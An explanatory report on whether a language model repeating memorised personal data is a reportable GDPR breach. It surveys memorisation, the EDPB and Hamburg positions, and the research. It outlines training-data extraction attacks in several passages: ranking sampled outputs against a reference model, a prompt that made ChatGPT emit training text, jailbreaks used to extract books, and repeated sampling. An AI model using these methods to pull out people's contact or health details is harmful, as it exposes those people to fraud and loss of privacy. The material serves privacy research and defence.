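# Is it a reportable data breach when an AI model repeats memorised personal data?

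## What are memorised personal data and what is a reportable breach?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train the models on large collections of text, much of it copied from the web, which include the names, addresses, phone numbers and life histories of real people. A model occasionally repeats such details to its users.

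In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to report many leaks and losses of personal data to a regulator, normally within 72 hours, and to warn the people affected when the danger to them is high. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to have the GDPR applied consistently across Europe, explains this duty in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), using examples such as lost USB keys, ransomware and network intrusions. A chatbot that recites a stranger's phone number does not closely resemble any of these. Whether somebody has to report it depends partly on how the number got into the model and partly on what the law means by a breach.

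### How training text stays in a model

Training data is the text a model learns from. According to *Large language models and data protection*, an explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, the main way to gather it is with automated scrapers that download whatever they can reach on news sites, blogs and social media. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.

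The model consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them, called weights or parameters. The computer combines a run of tokens with the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program takes a passage from the data, checks what probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and changes the weights slightly to raise that probability. If the probability is p, the error for the token (the "loss") is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and very large when p is close to 0. Once the program has worked through the data, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model further. Further training on a smaller, specialised collection, such as a company's own documents, is called fine-tuning.

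Much of what a model's weights encode is general. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after "The dog barked at the", assigns a higher probability to "cat" than to "moon". A model can learn this without seeing any particular document. But neither grammar nor general knowledge predicts the digits of a phone number, so training can lower the loss on those digits only by encoding them in the weights. A model has memorised specific training data when it retains them in this way, so that someone can recover them from it.

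Suppose the number has ten digits, one token each. A model with no information about it would give the right sequence a probability of one in ten billion. If training has raised the probability of each correct digit, given the ones before it, to 95%, a user who types the words that precede the number on the original page will get the whole number about 60% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times). The same thing can happen with long passages. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download from Meta, the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and had the software always pick the most probable token. The output continued word for word with text from the first Harry Potter novel.

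Memorisation is not always an engineering mistake. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites researchers who constructed learning tasks on which a model cannot reach high accuracy without memorising training data.

Personal data in a model's weights are hard to locate, though. Lemley and Cooper stress that even the people who build a model typically do not know precisely which pieces of information it retains, or where. A company therefore cannot look up whose phone numbers its model holds, and usually has to probe the model and study its outputs. Chatbots often choose tokens partly at random, so a question that produces a phone number today may produce something else tomorrow, and a filter between the model and the user may block the number altogether. The model memorises the data during training, and Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, call the later output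 a symptom of memorisation, not its cause. Months or years can pass between that training and the moment when somebody sees the data in an output.

Regurgitation is output that reproduces memorised training data, whether or not anyone tried to obtain them. An extraction attack is a deliberate attempt to recover training data from a model, and researchers have done this successfully with commercial chatbots. Membership inference means working out whether a person's record was in the training data, without recovering the record. One method is to check whether the model's loss on that record is unusually low. Membership inference can still do harm, as in NIST's example of data from a study of patients with a rare disease, where anyone who learns that a person took part has probably learned the diagnosis.

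Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing for copyright lawyers, count a text as memorised only if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. That test suits novels and newspaper articles better than personal data, because a phone number may be a tiny part of the page it came from, and a person's birthplace may appear on thousands of pages in different words. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) uses "regurgitation" more loosely, to cover outputs that "directly relate to training data". The looser meaning is more useful for privacy, since a correct phone number does the same damage whatever sentence surrounds it.

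### Three routes by which personal data leak

People use the phrase "AI data breach" for events that have little in common technically. One is an ordinary fault in servers or software, like the one that exposed some ChatGPT users' data in March 2023. More recently, an employee of the Singapore food company Bee Cheng Hiang used an AI tool to write the code for a mass marketing email. According to AsiaOne's *Nearly 100,000 affected* (2026), the email exposed the addresses of nearly 100,000 customers, and the company notified Singapore's data protection commission two days later. The addresses came from a customer list, not from a model's weights.

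Chatbots also receive personal data from users who paste in other people's information. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority warned that it had received several reports of such breaches. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Caution* (2024) explains that the chatbot company may gain unauthorised access to whatever the employee types. Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024) describes one case in which a family doctor's assistant entered patients' private information into a ChatGPT-based program, which stored it on the technology company's servers. On 1 December 2026, Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) announced that the Danish authority was paying closer attention to such use of public AI tools after receiving many breach notifications. A day later, B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger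 med AI* (2026) described a rising number of reports from public employees about the sharing of citizens' data with services like ChatGPT.

This report is about the third route, in which a model reproduces personal data from its training data. This can happen even if no server fails and the user who reads the output has supplied nothing confidential.

Personal data pasted into a chatbot can later be regurgitated. Privacy International points out that developers may use what people type into a chatbot to train later models, and the Dutch patients' details could have been used this way. If a later model repeated them to a stranger, there would be two disclosures to assess, one to the chatbot company when the assistant pasted the text and one to the stranger, perhaps a year or more afterwards. The authority would not learn of the second from a breach report about the first.

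AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions, have caused a kind of incident that fits none of the three descriptions well. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent modified personal data and accessed invoices. This incident, too, involved an organisation's live records and not memorised data.

### What the GDPR requires after a breach

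Under the GDPR, personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, even if that information is already public or harmless.

Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a hosting company might for a hospital. These roles do not match the ones common in AI regulation, where a provider develops a model or system and a deployer puts it to use. A provider that scrapes the web and trains a model for its own purposes looks like a controller. The same company may be only a processor when a customer supplies the data and decides what to do with them.

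Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a "breach of security" that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, that data. The EDPB's guidelines classify these results as breaches of availability, integrity or confidentiality. A regurgitated phone number, if it is a breach at all, is a breach of confidentiality. Under the guidelines, a breach is also a type of security incident. This requirement is hard to apply to language models, because regurgitation can happen while every part of the system runs as its developers built it.

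Article 33 requires the controller to notify the data protection authority, the public regulator that enforces the GDPR, of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The controller need not notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms, but it must still keep a record. The notification describes what happened, roughly how many people and records are involved, the likely consequences, and the measures the controller has taken or proposes. A processor that discovers a breach tells the controller without undue delay, and the controller assesses the risk.

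Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the individuals affected, but only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk. An organisation that fails to make either notification can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Breach notification is meant to protect people after something has gone wrong. The EDPB lists identity theft, fraud, discrimination, damage to reputation and the loss of professional secrecy among the harms a breach can cause. A controller that notifies the authority can get advice on whether to warn the people affected, and the authority can order a warning if the controller is reluctant. The warning tells people what the risks are and how to protect themselves, and it works best when they can act on it. A customer can change a leaked password, but a person whose phone number is in a model's weights cannot remove it. They can still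 watch for fraudulent calls, and a provider that knows about the problem can try to block the output.

The rules may soon become narrower. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. *The EU's digital omnibus*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that the package would extend the deadline for notifying the authority to 96 hours and require notification only when a breach poses a high risk, the threshold that now applies to warning individuals. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position, but negotiations still had to wait for the European Parliament to agree its own. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) noted in early November that no obligation had yet changed, so the 72-hour rule remained in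 force.

### Three example outputs

The following cases are invented. In each, the model answers correctly from its weights alone, without searching the web or opening a file.

In example A, a user asks a chatbot where a public official was born, and the chatbot names the town. The birthplace is personal data even though it appears in the official's published biography, in encyclopaedias and in years of news coverage. Models also retain this sort of fact most readily. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that memorisation rose with a person's presence on the web and with model size.

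In example B, a user asks for the contact details of a private person, and the chatbot gives her phone number. The number comes from an old club membership list on a web page that she has forgotten and almost nobody visits. Staufer's finding suggests that a model is less likely to retain facts about her than about the official, but she has more to lose if it does. She never chose a public role, and a caller who would not have found the page can now get her number by asking the chatbot. The page was public, but that does not settle how much privacy she could reasonably expect. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models for studying memorisation, notes that people still expect privacy when developers reuse public information for training.

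In Example C, a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own clinical notes to help staff draft letters. A user who is not involved in a patient's care types a few ordinary opening words, and the model completes them with that patient's note, including the name and diagnosis. The note was never public, and professional secrecy covers it. According to *The Model's Language Matters* (2025), a comparative study of privacy in language models, medical datasets typically include sensitive patient records, and models can leak such training data after deployment. The hospital's leak rate is harder to estimate because, as *Hubble* points out, memorisation proceeds differently in fine-tuning than in the original training. But the hospital knows exactly which records it used and whose they are.

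## How much personal data can be extracted from models?

Researchers have recovered real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from many language models, though the amount varies widely even within one experiment. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) recovered about one in four of the email addresses that occurred at least fifty times in their models' training data, but only about one in 600 of those that occurred once. These were small models with public training data. Outsiders can rarely see a commercial chatbot's training data, which makes its leaks harder to measure.

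### How an extraction attack works

An attacker can extract memorised data without breaking into anything, by sending prompts as any user can and collecting a large number of outputs. Most of this text is new, so the attacker ranks the outputs by how likely each is to contain memorised text. A high probability under the model is one clue, but clichés and runs of consecutive numbers also get high probabilities. A stronger clue is that the model gives a passage a much higher probability than a reference does, such as a smaller model that had less room to memorise rare text. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAP* that most measures of memorisation are essentially comparisons of this kind. Finally, the attacker checks the highest-ranked passages against the training data or, if that is secret, against the web.

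In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted memorised text from GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. They generated 600,000 passages, ranked them in several ways and selected 1,800 to check. They checked these first by searching the web and then, with OpenAI's help, against the training data, and found memorised text in 604. Of those 604 passages, 46 named individuals outside news reports and 32 included contact details, half of them for businesses and half for private people. The attack therefore yielded personal data on a few dozen people. Running GPT-2 cost little, but people had to check the candidates by hand.

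Chatbots at first seemed less likely to reveal training data, because developers train them further to answer questions and refuse some requests. Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted almost no training data from ChatGPT with ordinary methods. They then found a type of prompt that made the model abandon its chatbot style and produce text resembling its original training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the team compared the outputs with several terabytes of public web text. They counted only matches of at least 50 consecutive tokens, which are very unlikely to occur by chance.

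Nasr's team searched 15,000 of the outputs for anything that looked like contact details, names or birthdays, then checked whether it appeared in the same web text. They found memorised personal data in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8% contained real personal data. Both percentages come from a successful attack on one model in 2023, and ordinary conversations would have produced far less memorised data.

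In a more recent test, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues extracted substantial parts of copyrighted books from commercial models almost word for word, in some cases using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Commercial models evidently still hold memorised text that their safeguards usually keep them from repeating. But a well-known book may occur in the training data many times, so the result does not show how often models would repeat phone numbers. The experiments on personal data described below all used open models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they do not show how much a current chatbot would disclose.

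### Real and invented phone numbers

A language model can produce a convincing phone number without having memorised one. It learns the general pattern in training, such as which area codes exist and how many digits follow, and can fill in the rest by sampling. The resulting number may be unassigned, or it may happen to belong to somebody unconnected to the person named in the output. A user can't tell from the text whether the number was memorised or invented, and asking the model whether it is real only produces more generated text.

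Makhlouf's team measured how often this happens in seven models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from those emails, then compared 315,000 model outputs with the list. The experiment took 45.5 hours of computing on graphics processors.

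In some runs the prompt was only a blank email header, with no text from any real email. From 5,000 such prompts, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J-6B produced on average 374 distinct email addresses that were on the list. These made up only 7.5% of the distinct strings it produced that looked like email addresses. An even smaller share matched when GPT-Neo-1.3B, a smaller model, was prompted with sentences that invited contact details. An average run produced 1,632 apparent email addresses, of which 27 were on the list, and 939 apparent phone numbers, of which 15 were. Counting all the apparent contact details from these runs would have overstated the verified leak about sixtyfold.

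The verified figures are a lower bound, because an unmatched address could still be real and come from another part of the Pile. They also cover only the address or number itself, so an output that attached a real number to the wrong person would still count.

If the training data are secret, a model's output can only be checked against the real world, for example by asking the person concerned. This can show that a detail is correct, but not how the model produced it. A correct email address may be a guess, since many consist of a first name, a dot and a surname. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that such guesses account for most of the leaks reported in earlier research.

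One study tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each email address or phone number was already in the prompt. It calculated this overlap by dividing the length of the longest string of characters shared with the prompt by the length of the address or number. When the prompt was the text that had preceded an email address in the training data, the largest model completed 527 addresses correctly, about 1.1% of those tested. The average overlap was 90% for these addresses and 50% for the ones it got wrong. Among addresses with less than 50% overlap, the success rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers came after a nearly identical number, such as the same office's fax line.

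The researchers also asked for lists of contact details without naming anybody. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, less than 0.3% of what it generated in each category. Luo's team consider this negligible, partly because many of the outputs were generic addresses such as "info@". Even at this low rate, a company with 2,074 real phone numbers in its outputs would still have to find out whose they were.

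Overlap with the prompt cannot explain the addresses that GPT-J-6B produced from a blank header. The model could still have guessed them by combining common names with Enron's address format, as Makhlouf's team acknowledge, and phone numbers within one company often share their first digits. However, such guesses should not depend much on how often a particular address occurred in training. In Makhlouf's data that frequency made an enormous difference, which suggests that most of the recovered addresses were memorised.

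If a model outputs someone's address, a correct guess harms that person just as much as a memorised address. The distinction between guessing and memorising matters more for the legal question of whether the model itself contains the address.

### Which personal data models memorise

The table shows how many of the Enron email addresses turned up in at least one of the 315,000 outputs.

| Occurrences in the training data | Addresses | Recovered | Share recovered |
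|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

Phone numbers followed the same pattern. The rate rose from 1.4% for numbers that occurred once to 26.3% for those that occurred 46 times or more. A number can occur that often just because it is in an email signature that every reply quotes. The woman in example B, whose number was on one forgotten page, would be in the top row of the table unless other sites had copied the membership list.

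Studies of real training data cannot completely separate the effect of repetition from everything else that makes a model likely to memorise a passage. *Hubble* therefore inserted biographies into the training data, choosing at random how often each would occur. When a biography occurred 16 times, an attacker who already had most of it could extract the missing details from an eight-billion-parameter model with nearly 100% accuracy. An attacker who had only the person's name did much worse.

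The same number of copies had less effect when the researchers trained the model on five times as much text, so memorisation depends on how frequent the data are relative to the whole collection. It also depends on when the data appear. A smaller model given the biographies only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while one given them in the last quarter memorised more than if they had been spread throughout.

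Larger models generally memorise more. Makhlouf's team compared four models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. Given blank headers, a model with 160 million parameters produced six real addresses per run. A model about nine times larger, with 1.4 billion parameters, produced 263, over 40 times as many.

Repetition has a strong effect on memorisation, but rare data are also a concern because, among details that occur equally often, a model memorises the ones it cannot work out from anything else. Ustaomeroglu's team fine-tuned models on invented job applications, in which each applicant had a "portal number" calculated from other details in the file. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and memorised almost no individual numbers, but when it was too hard, they memorised the numbers. Models memorise real phone numbers, and the link between a patient's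 name and an unusual diagnosis, for the same reason.

Fine-tuning makes memorisation worse because the collection of documents is usually small and the model trains on it several times. Developers normally stop training when performance on a separate set of test documents no longer improves. Ustaomeroglu's team found that memorisation kept rising until training had run about ten times as long as that, so stopping on time prevents much of it. Memorisation was also higher when there were fewer documents and when each training step changed the weights more. Model size had no consistent effect in these experiments when training stopped on time.

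Stopping training on time protects unusual records the least. In one experiment, 1% of the applications contained a random four-digit number. The models memorised these numbers much more strongly than when they trained on those few applications alone. Performance on the ordinary applications was still improving, so training continued, and each extra pass gave the models another chance to memorise the numbers. Similarly, the hospital in example C might see good test results because its model is getting better at routine letters, while the model is also memorising letters about the few patients with rare conditions.

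### What repeated sampling adds

Chatbots choose their tokens partly at random, so a single attempt says little about whether a model can disclose something. Suppose that one output contains a given phone number with probability p. The chance that it does not is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent outputs all fail to contain it is (1 − p)^n. The number therefore appears at least once with probability

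1 − (1 − p)^n.

If training has raised the probability of each correct digit in a ten-digit number to 50%, the probability of the whole number is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. A user who tries once will almost certainly get a wrong number, but a user who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting the right one at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000). The chance reaches 95% after roughly 3,000 attempts.

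The attacker still has to recognise the right number among hundreds of wrong ones. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), which developed this approach, notes that people can often verify phone and credit card numbers by other means. An attacker who can check the numbers this way loses little by needing several attempts.

Researchers had usually tested for memorisation by giving the model the start of a training document, always taking the most probable next token, and checking whether the output matched the rest. Hayes's team used 10,000 Enron emails to compare this method with repeated sampling, with 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. The usual method's single attempt recovered 1.3% of the targets from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. With enough samples, the figure rose to 9.04%. For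 the 12-billion-parameter version, it rose from 3.07% to 16.07%.

A single-attempt test can also overstate the risk. When the researchers counted only targets that were 99.9% certain to appear, the smaller model needed more than 169 samples per prompt to match the 1.3%. A provider can therefore reduce the risk by limiting how often people can repeat a query, although an attacker with many accounts may get round the limit.

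With enough attempts, a model might by chance produce a passage it was never trained on. To check for this, Hayes's team ran the same test on 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. With 500,000 samples per prompt, 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Nearly all the recovered text must therefore have been memorised.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, applied the formula to contact details. They fine-tuned a conventional model with 1.1 billion parameters on Enron emails and prompted it with 3,000 passages that had each preceded an email address. With 10,000 samples per passage, 213 of the addresses had at least an even chance of appearing, as did 5 of 3,000 phone numbers. For a diffusion model of the same size, which fills in gaps throughout a text instead of writing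 from left to right, the counts were 16 email addresses and no phone numbers.

A company can calculate p, the probability that its model will output a known phone number in response to a given prompt, by running the prompt and number through the model and multiplying the probabilities of the number's tokens. This avoids having to generate thousands of outputs. The result applies only to that prompt and those sampling settings, but a provider that has received a complaint could use it to estimate how often the disclosure is likely to recur.

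The formula applies to accidental disclosures as well as attacks. If one in a million answers to a common question included a private person's phone number, there would be about a 63% chance of it appearing at least once in a million answers, even if nobody was looking for it.

### Different wording and other languages

Most of these experiments used prompts copied from the training data, and an ordinary user would rarely type the exact words that preceded somebody's phone number. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026), Nazare, Profico and colleagues tested how much the wording matters. They gave seven models English web passages that led up to 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. With the original wording, GPT-J-6B completed 726 of the email addresses and 495 of the phone numbers, about one in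 six of each.

The researchers then translated the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German. The multilingual models, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, disclosed up to 91% as many Twitter handles as in English, up to 69% as many email addresses and up to 29% as many phone numbers. Models trained mainly on English disclosed at most 17% as many email addresses as in English and hardly any phone numbers. A search for a sample of the translations found no copies online, so the models had probably not seen them. But translation leaves names and usernames unchanged, and the models may have guessed some of the handles and email addresses from those names, as Luo and Chen's work would suggest. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the phone numbers, but phone number disclosures also fell by the largest proportion after translation.

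Rewording prevented more leaks than translation did. When the researchers paraphrased the English passages, the models disclosed about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses. Paraphrasing in another language cut the figure to about a tenth.

Such protection depends on the training data containing only one version of the text. *Hubble* also tested models trained on many paraphrases of the same biography, and these could supply its details when questions were worded in new ways. When the biography was repeated many times, the larger of these models was better at supplying details from a name alone than a model trained on exact copies. The official's birthplace in example A is easy to retrieve because years of news coverage have described it in different words.

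The language of the training data may also affect how much a model repeats. For *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned small models on medical sentences and prompted them with five words at a time. The Italian model reproduced more than 8,000 distinct fragments, the Spanish one over 6,000, the French one about 1,200 and the English one fewer than 1,000. The researchers attribute the differences to the structure of the languages, but they started from a different pre-trained model for each language, so some of the variation may come from the models. Either way, a leak rate measured in English may be a poor guide for an Italian hospital.

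### What membership inference can show

Membership inference requires the attacker to already have a candidate record, and it gives only a statistical indication of whether that record was in the training data. Researchers often score a method by the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random record that was not in the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

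The scores are poor for large collections of web text. Luo and Chen's team tried eight methods on passages containing email addresses, and nearly all the scores were between 0.50 and 0.60. Mishra's team did little better with their fine-tuned medical models, classifying between 50% and 59% of records correctly, depending on the language. Someone who suspects that a chatbot learned from their old blog could not prove it with these methods.

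Reporting only an attack's average success rate can hide individuals who are much more exposed. *Hubble* found that membership inference became easier as the number of copies increased. Ustaomeroglu's team cite an audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues (2026), in which the attack barely beat chance overall but was almost perfect for some patients. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

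Some published scores are much higher because they measure something else. Makhlouf's team reached 0.895 on one dataset, but they were testing whether a document was in a database that the chatbot searches before answering. That result concerns the security of the database, not what the model has memorised.

Personal data may still be extractable from a model even when membership inference scores poorly on it. A company investigating its own model has the training data, so it does not need membership inference to find out who is in it. The technique is more useful to the company as a test of memorisation. The company can compare how the model responds to details from the training data with how it responds to similar details that were not in the training data, and look separately at the most sensitive ones.

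### How far technical defences reduce leakage

Because repetition has such a large effect, the obvious first step is to delete duplicates from the training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2022) found that models trained on deduplicated text emitted memorised passages about ten times less often. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal et al., 2022) found that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times more often than one with a single copy.

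In Makhlouf's experiment, a fifth of the email addresses occurred 14 times or more, and these accounted for 83% of the addresses recovered. Ordinary deduplication can miss this kind of repetition because it looks for repeated documents or long passages, so a phone number that appears in hundreds of different emails may remain. The Enron emails in the Pile had already been through some deduplication, and thousands of addresses still occurred at least 50 times. To remove such repetition, a developer would have to look for repeated personal details specifically.

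Output filters block text before it reaches the user. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023), by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues, describes a filter that stopped a model from producing any exact copy of its training data. The model still produced close copies with small changes in spelling, spacing or capitals. A filter for phone numbers, for example, would also have to catch digits written as words. Output filters also leave the model's weights unchanged, so they cannot protect anyone once the developer has published the model, because others can download it and run it without the filter.

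Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reproduces particular data, without retraining it from scratch. It would be the most natural response to a complaint, but it is hard to do thoroughly. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. This rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The tests used news and books, so results for phone numbers could differ. Nazare's team also cite research in which facts that developers had removed in English usually survived in Spanish or Chinese. A provider that checks only the original prompt after unlearning may therefore conclude too early that the data are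 gone.

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the software limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise, so that the finished model would be almost as likely to behave the same way without that example. The guarantee is weaker for a person whose details occur in many examples. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas et al., 2023) found that a model fine-tuned with differential privacy still leaked about 3% of the personal details in its training data.

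Stronger differential privacy settings add more noise, so the model learns less. When Ustaomeroglu's team fine-tuned models on student essays and clinical cases, differential privacy reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only at settings that removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. About a dozen simpler techniques barely reduced memorisation.

Their own method, TRAP, is an attempt to avoid this trade-off. The developer splits the documents into two halves and trains a reference model on one of them. While the main model trains on the other half, the software calculates for each token

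A = log p(main model) − log p(reference model).

If a pattern appears in both halves, such as the usual wording of a referral letter, both models learn it and the advantage A stays near zero. A patient's phone number occurs in only one half, so memorising it raises A. The software adds a penalty of w × max(0, A − ε) to the loss, where w sets the strength of the penalty and ε is the largest advantage that goes unpenalised. Nobody has to label the sensitive passages beforehand.

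TRAP removed most of the measured memorisation in the essays and clinical cases while barely reducing performance. In the job applications with random four-digit numbers, it brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model, and the loss on new documents rose by only a few thousandths. For a hospital, this looks more practical than strong differential privacy, but it offers no guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. The main model also learns from only half of the documents. Most importantly, TRAP works during training, so it cannot fix a leak discovered in a model already in use.

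## Does a trained model contain personal data?

Researchers can recover phone numbers and email addresses from some models, but European regulators and lawyers disagree about whether those models contain personal data in the legal sense. The GDPR applies whenever someone processes personal data, and storing the data counts as processing. If a model's weights contain personal data, a company that keeps a copy has to secure it much as it would secure a customer database. Otherwise, the company's duties cover the training data and the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not the weights.

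Recital 26, part of the GDPR's preamble, treats a person as identifiable if the controller or anybody else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", and much of the dispute concerns that phrase. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about IP addresses, the EU Court of Justice excluded means that the law prohibits or that would take disproportionate time, money and labour. Regulators on both sides of the dispute cite the same paragraph of that judgment.

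### The case that a model stores no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper that Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) published in July 2024, begins with how a model handles text. Software splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns which tokens tend to follow which. The same tokens occur in many other words: "Mü" followed by "he" makes "Mühe", the German for "effort". The authority argues that neither the tokens nor the learned relationships contain information about a particular Mia Müller.

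The Court has accepted IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, and all of these point to a specific person or to something connected with that person. The authority sees no such link in a model's weights. It also rejects the comparison with encryption, because nobody can recover the full training data from a model's weights the way someone with the right key can recover a whole encrypted file.

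HmbBfDI acknowledges that researchers have extracted training data, but doubts that such attacks are "reasonably likely". They require expertise and time, and the attacker needs the training data to tell memorised details from invented ones. The $200 that Nasr's team spent on ChatGPT covered the queries but not the researchers' work or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. An attacker who deliberately bypasses a model's safeguards may also be breaking German law.

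The Danish data protection authority took a similar position in guidance for public bodies in October 2023. According to HmbBfDI's summary, the Danish authority sees a model as merely the result of processing personal data, like a statistical report that contains only aggregated figures and conclusions. *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), a submission by the German digital industry association Bitkom, defines storage as keeping data so that someone can retrieve them in their original format. Bitkom argues that models only encode statistical relationships.

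These arguments fit most of the training data, which nobody can recover from the weights, but they work less well for the part that a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B continued a Harry Potter novel word for word, which meets Bitkom's definition of retrieval in the original format. The argument about tokens would also exclude many other kinds of personal data. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, compares a model to a scanned CV. The image file contains only numbers describing pixels, and nobody can read it without suitable software, but it is still personal data.

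Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, respond to the Danish comparison between a model and a statistical report. They argue that a user can give a model somebody's name and get personal data back, which is impossible with a statistical report. They add that inaccurate information can still be personal data, just as a blurred photograph may still identify someone.

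The researchers also edited the weights of GPT-J-6B so that it completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Macron" instead of "Trump". Its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same, but when they asked about the president in different words, the model still answered "Trump". They conclude that models store facts about people and that developers can edit those facts, though not reliably. They deliberately chose a well-known fact, so the experiment is weak evidence about a phone number that occurred once in the training data.

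Hamburg's argument about effort is its most serious one, because the law excludes far-fetched means of identification. But some personal data can be obtained simply by asking, as VISCHER did when it got Donald Trump's date of birth from GPT-4o. An attacker can check a phone number by ringing it, without seeing any training data. Recital 26 also counts the controller's own means, and a developer already has the training data.

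### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, noting that national authorities had no common position. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the Board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in a different mathematical form and still be recoverable. Authorities should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, taking "utmost account" of the opinion.

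The EDPB considers a model anonymous if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about the people in its training data, using means reasonably likely to be used, is insignificant. This covers both extracting the data directly from the model and obtaining them through queries, whether or not the user intended to. The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a model with a low average leak rate is not anonymous if a few people's details are easy to obtain.

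The opinion expressly includes "probabilistic" extraction but sets no numerical threshold, which leaves a lot to the authority's judgement. A phone number that appears in one output in 1,000 may seem safe to an authority that assumes a user will ask once, but not to one that assumes an attacker will ask several thousand times.

Authorities judge which means are reasonably likely to be used by looking at how unusual the training records are, who can use the model, what other information those people have, and how much time and money extraction would take. They may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods. They also consider what someone could do with direct access to the weights, where no output filter would stop them. If a model withstands a known attack, that is evidence only about that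 attack.

Some models automatically fail the test for anonymity. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. Other models need a thorough evaluation, for which the controller must supply evidence, including test results and a description of the attacks it considered. If the data protection authority cannot confirm that the controller took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find that the controller has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR.

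Under the opinion, a model needs a thorough evaluation if it is possible to single out a person, link records about them or infer information from it. The model can still fall outside the definition of personal data if the remaining likelihood is insignificant. Nolte and colleagues read the opinion more strictly. They say that all three must be impossible, and they take the opinion to imply that most models trained on personal data are themselves personal data.

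### Whether the answer depends on the user

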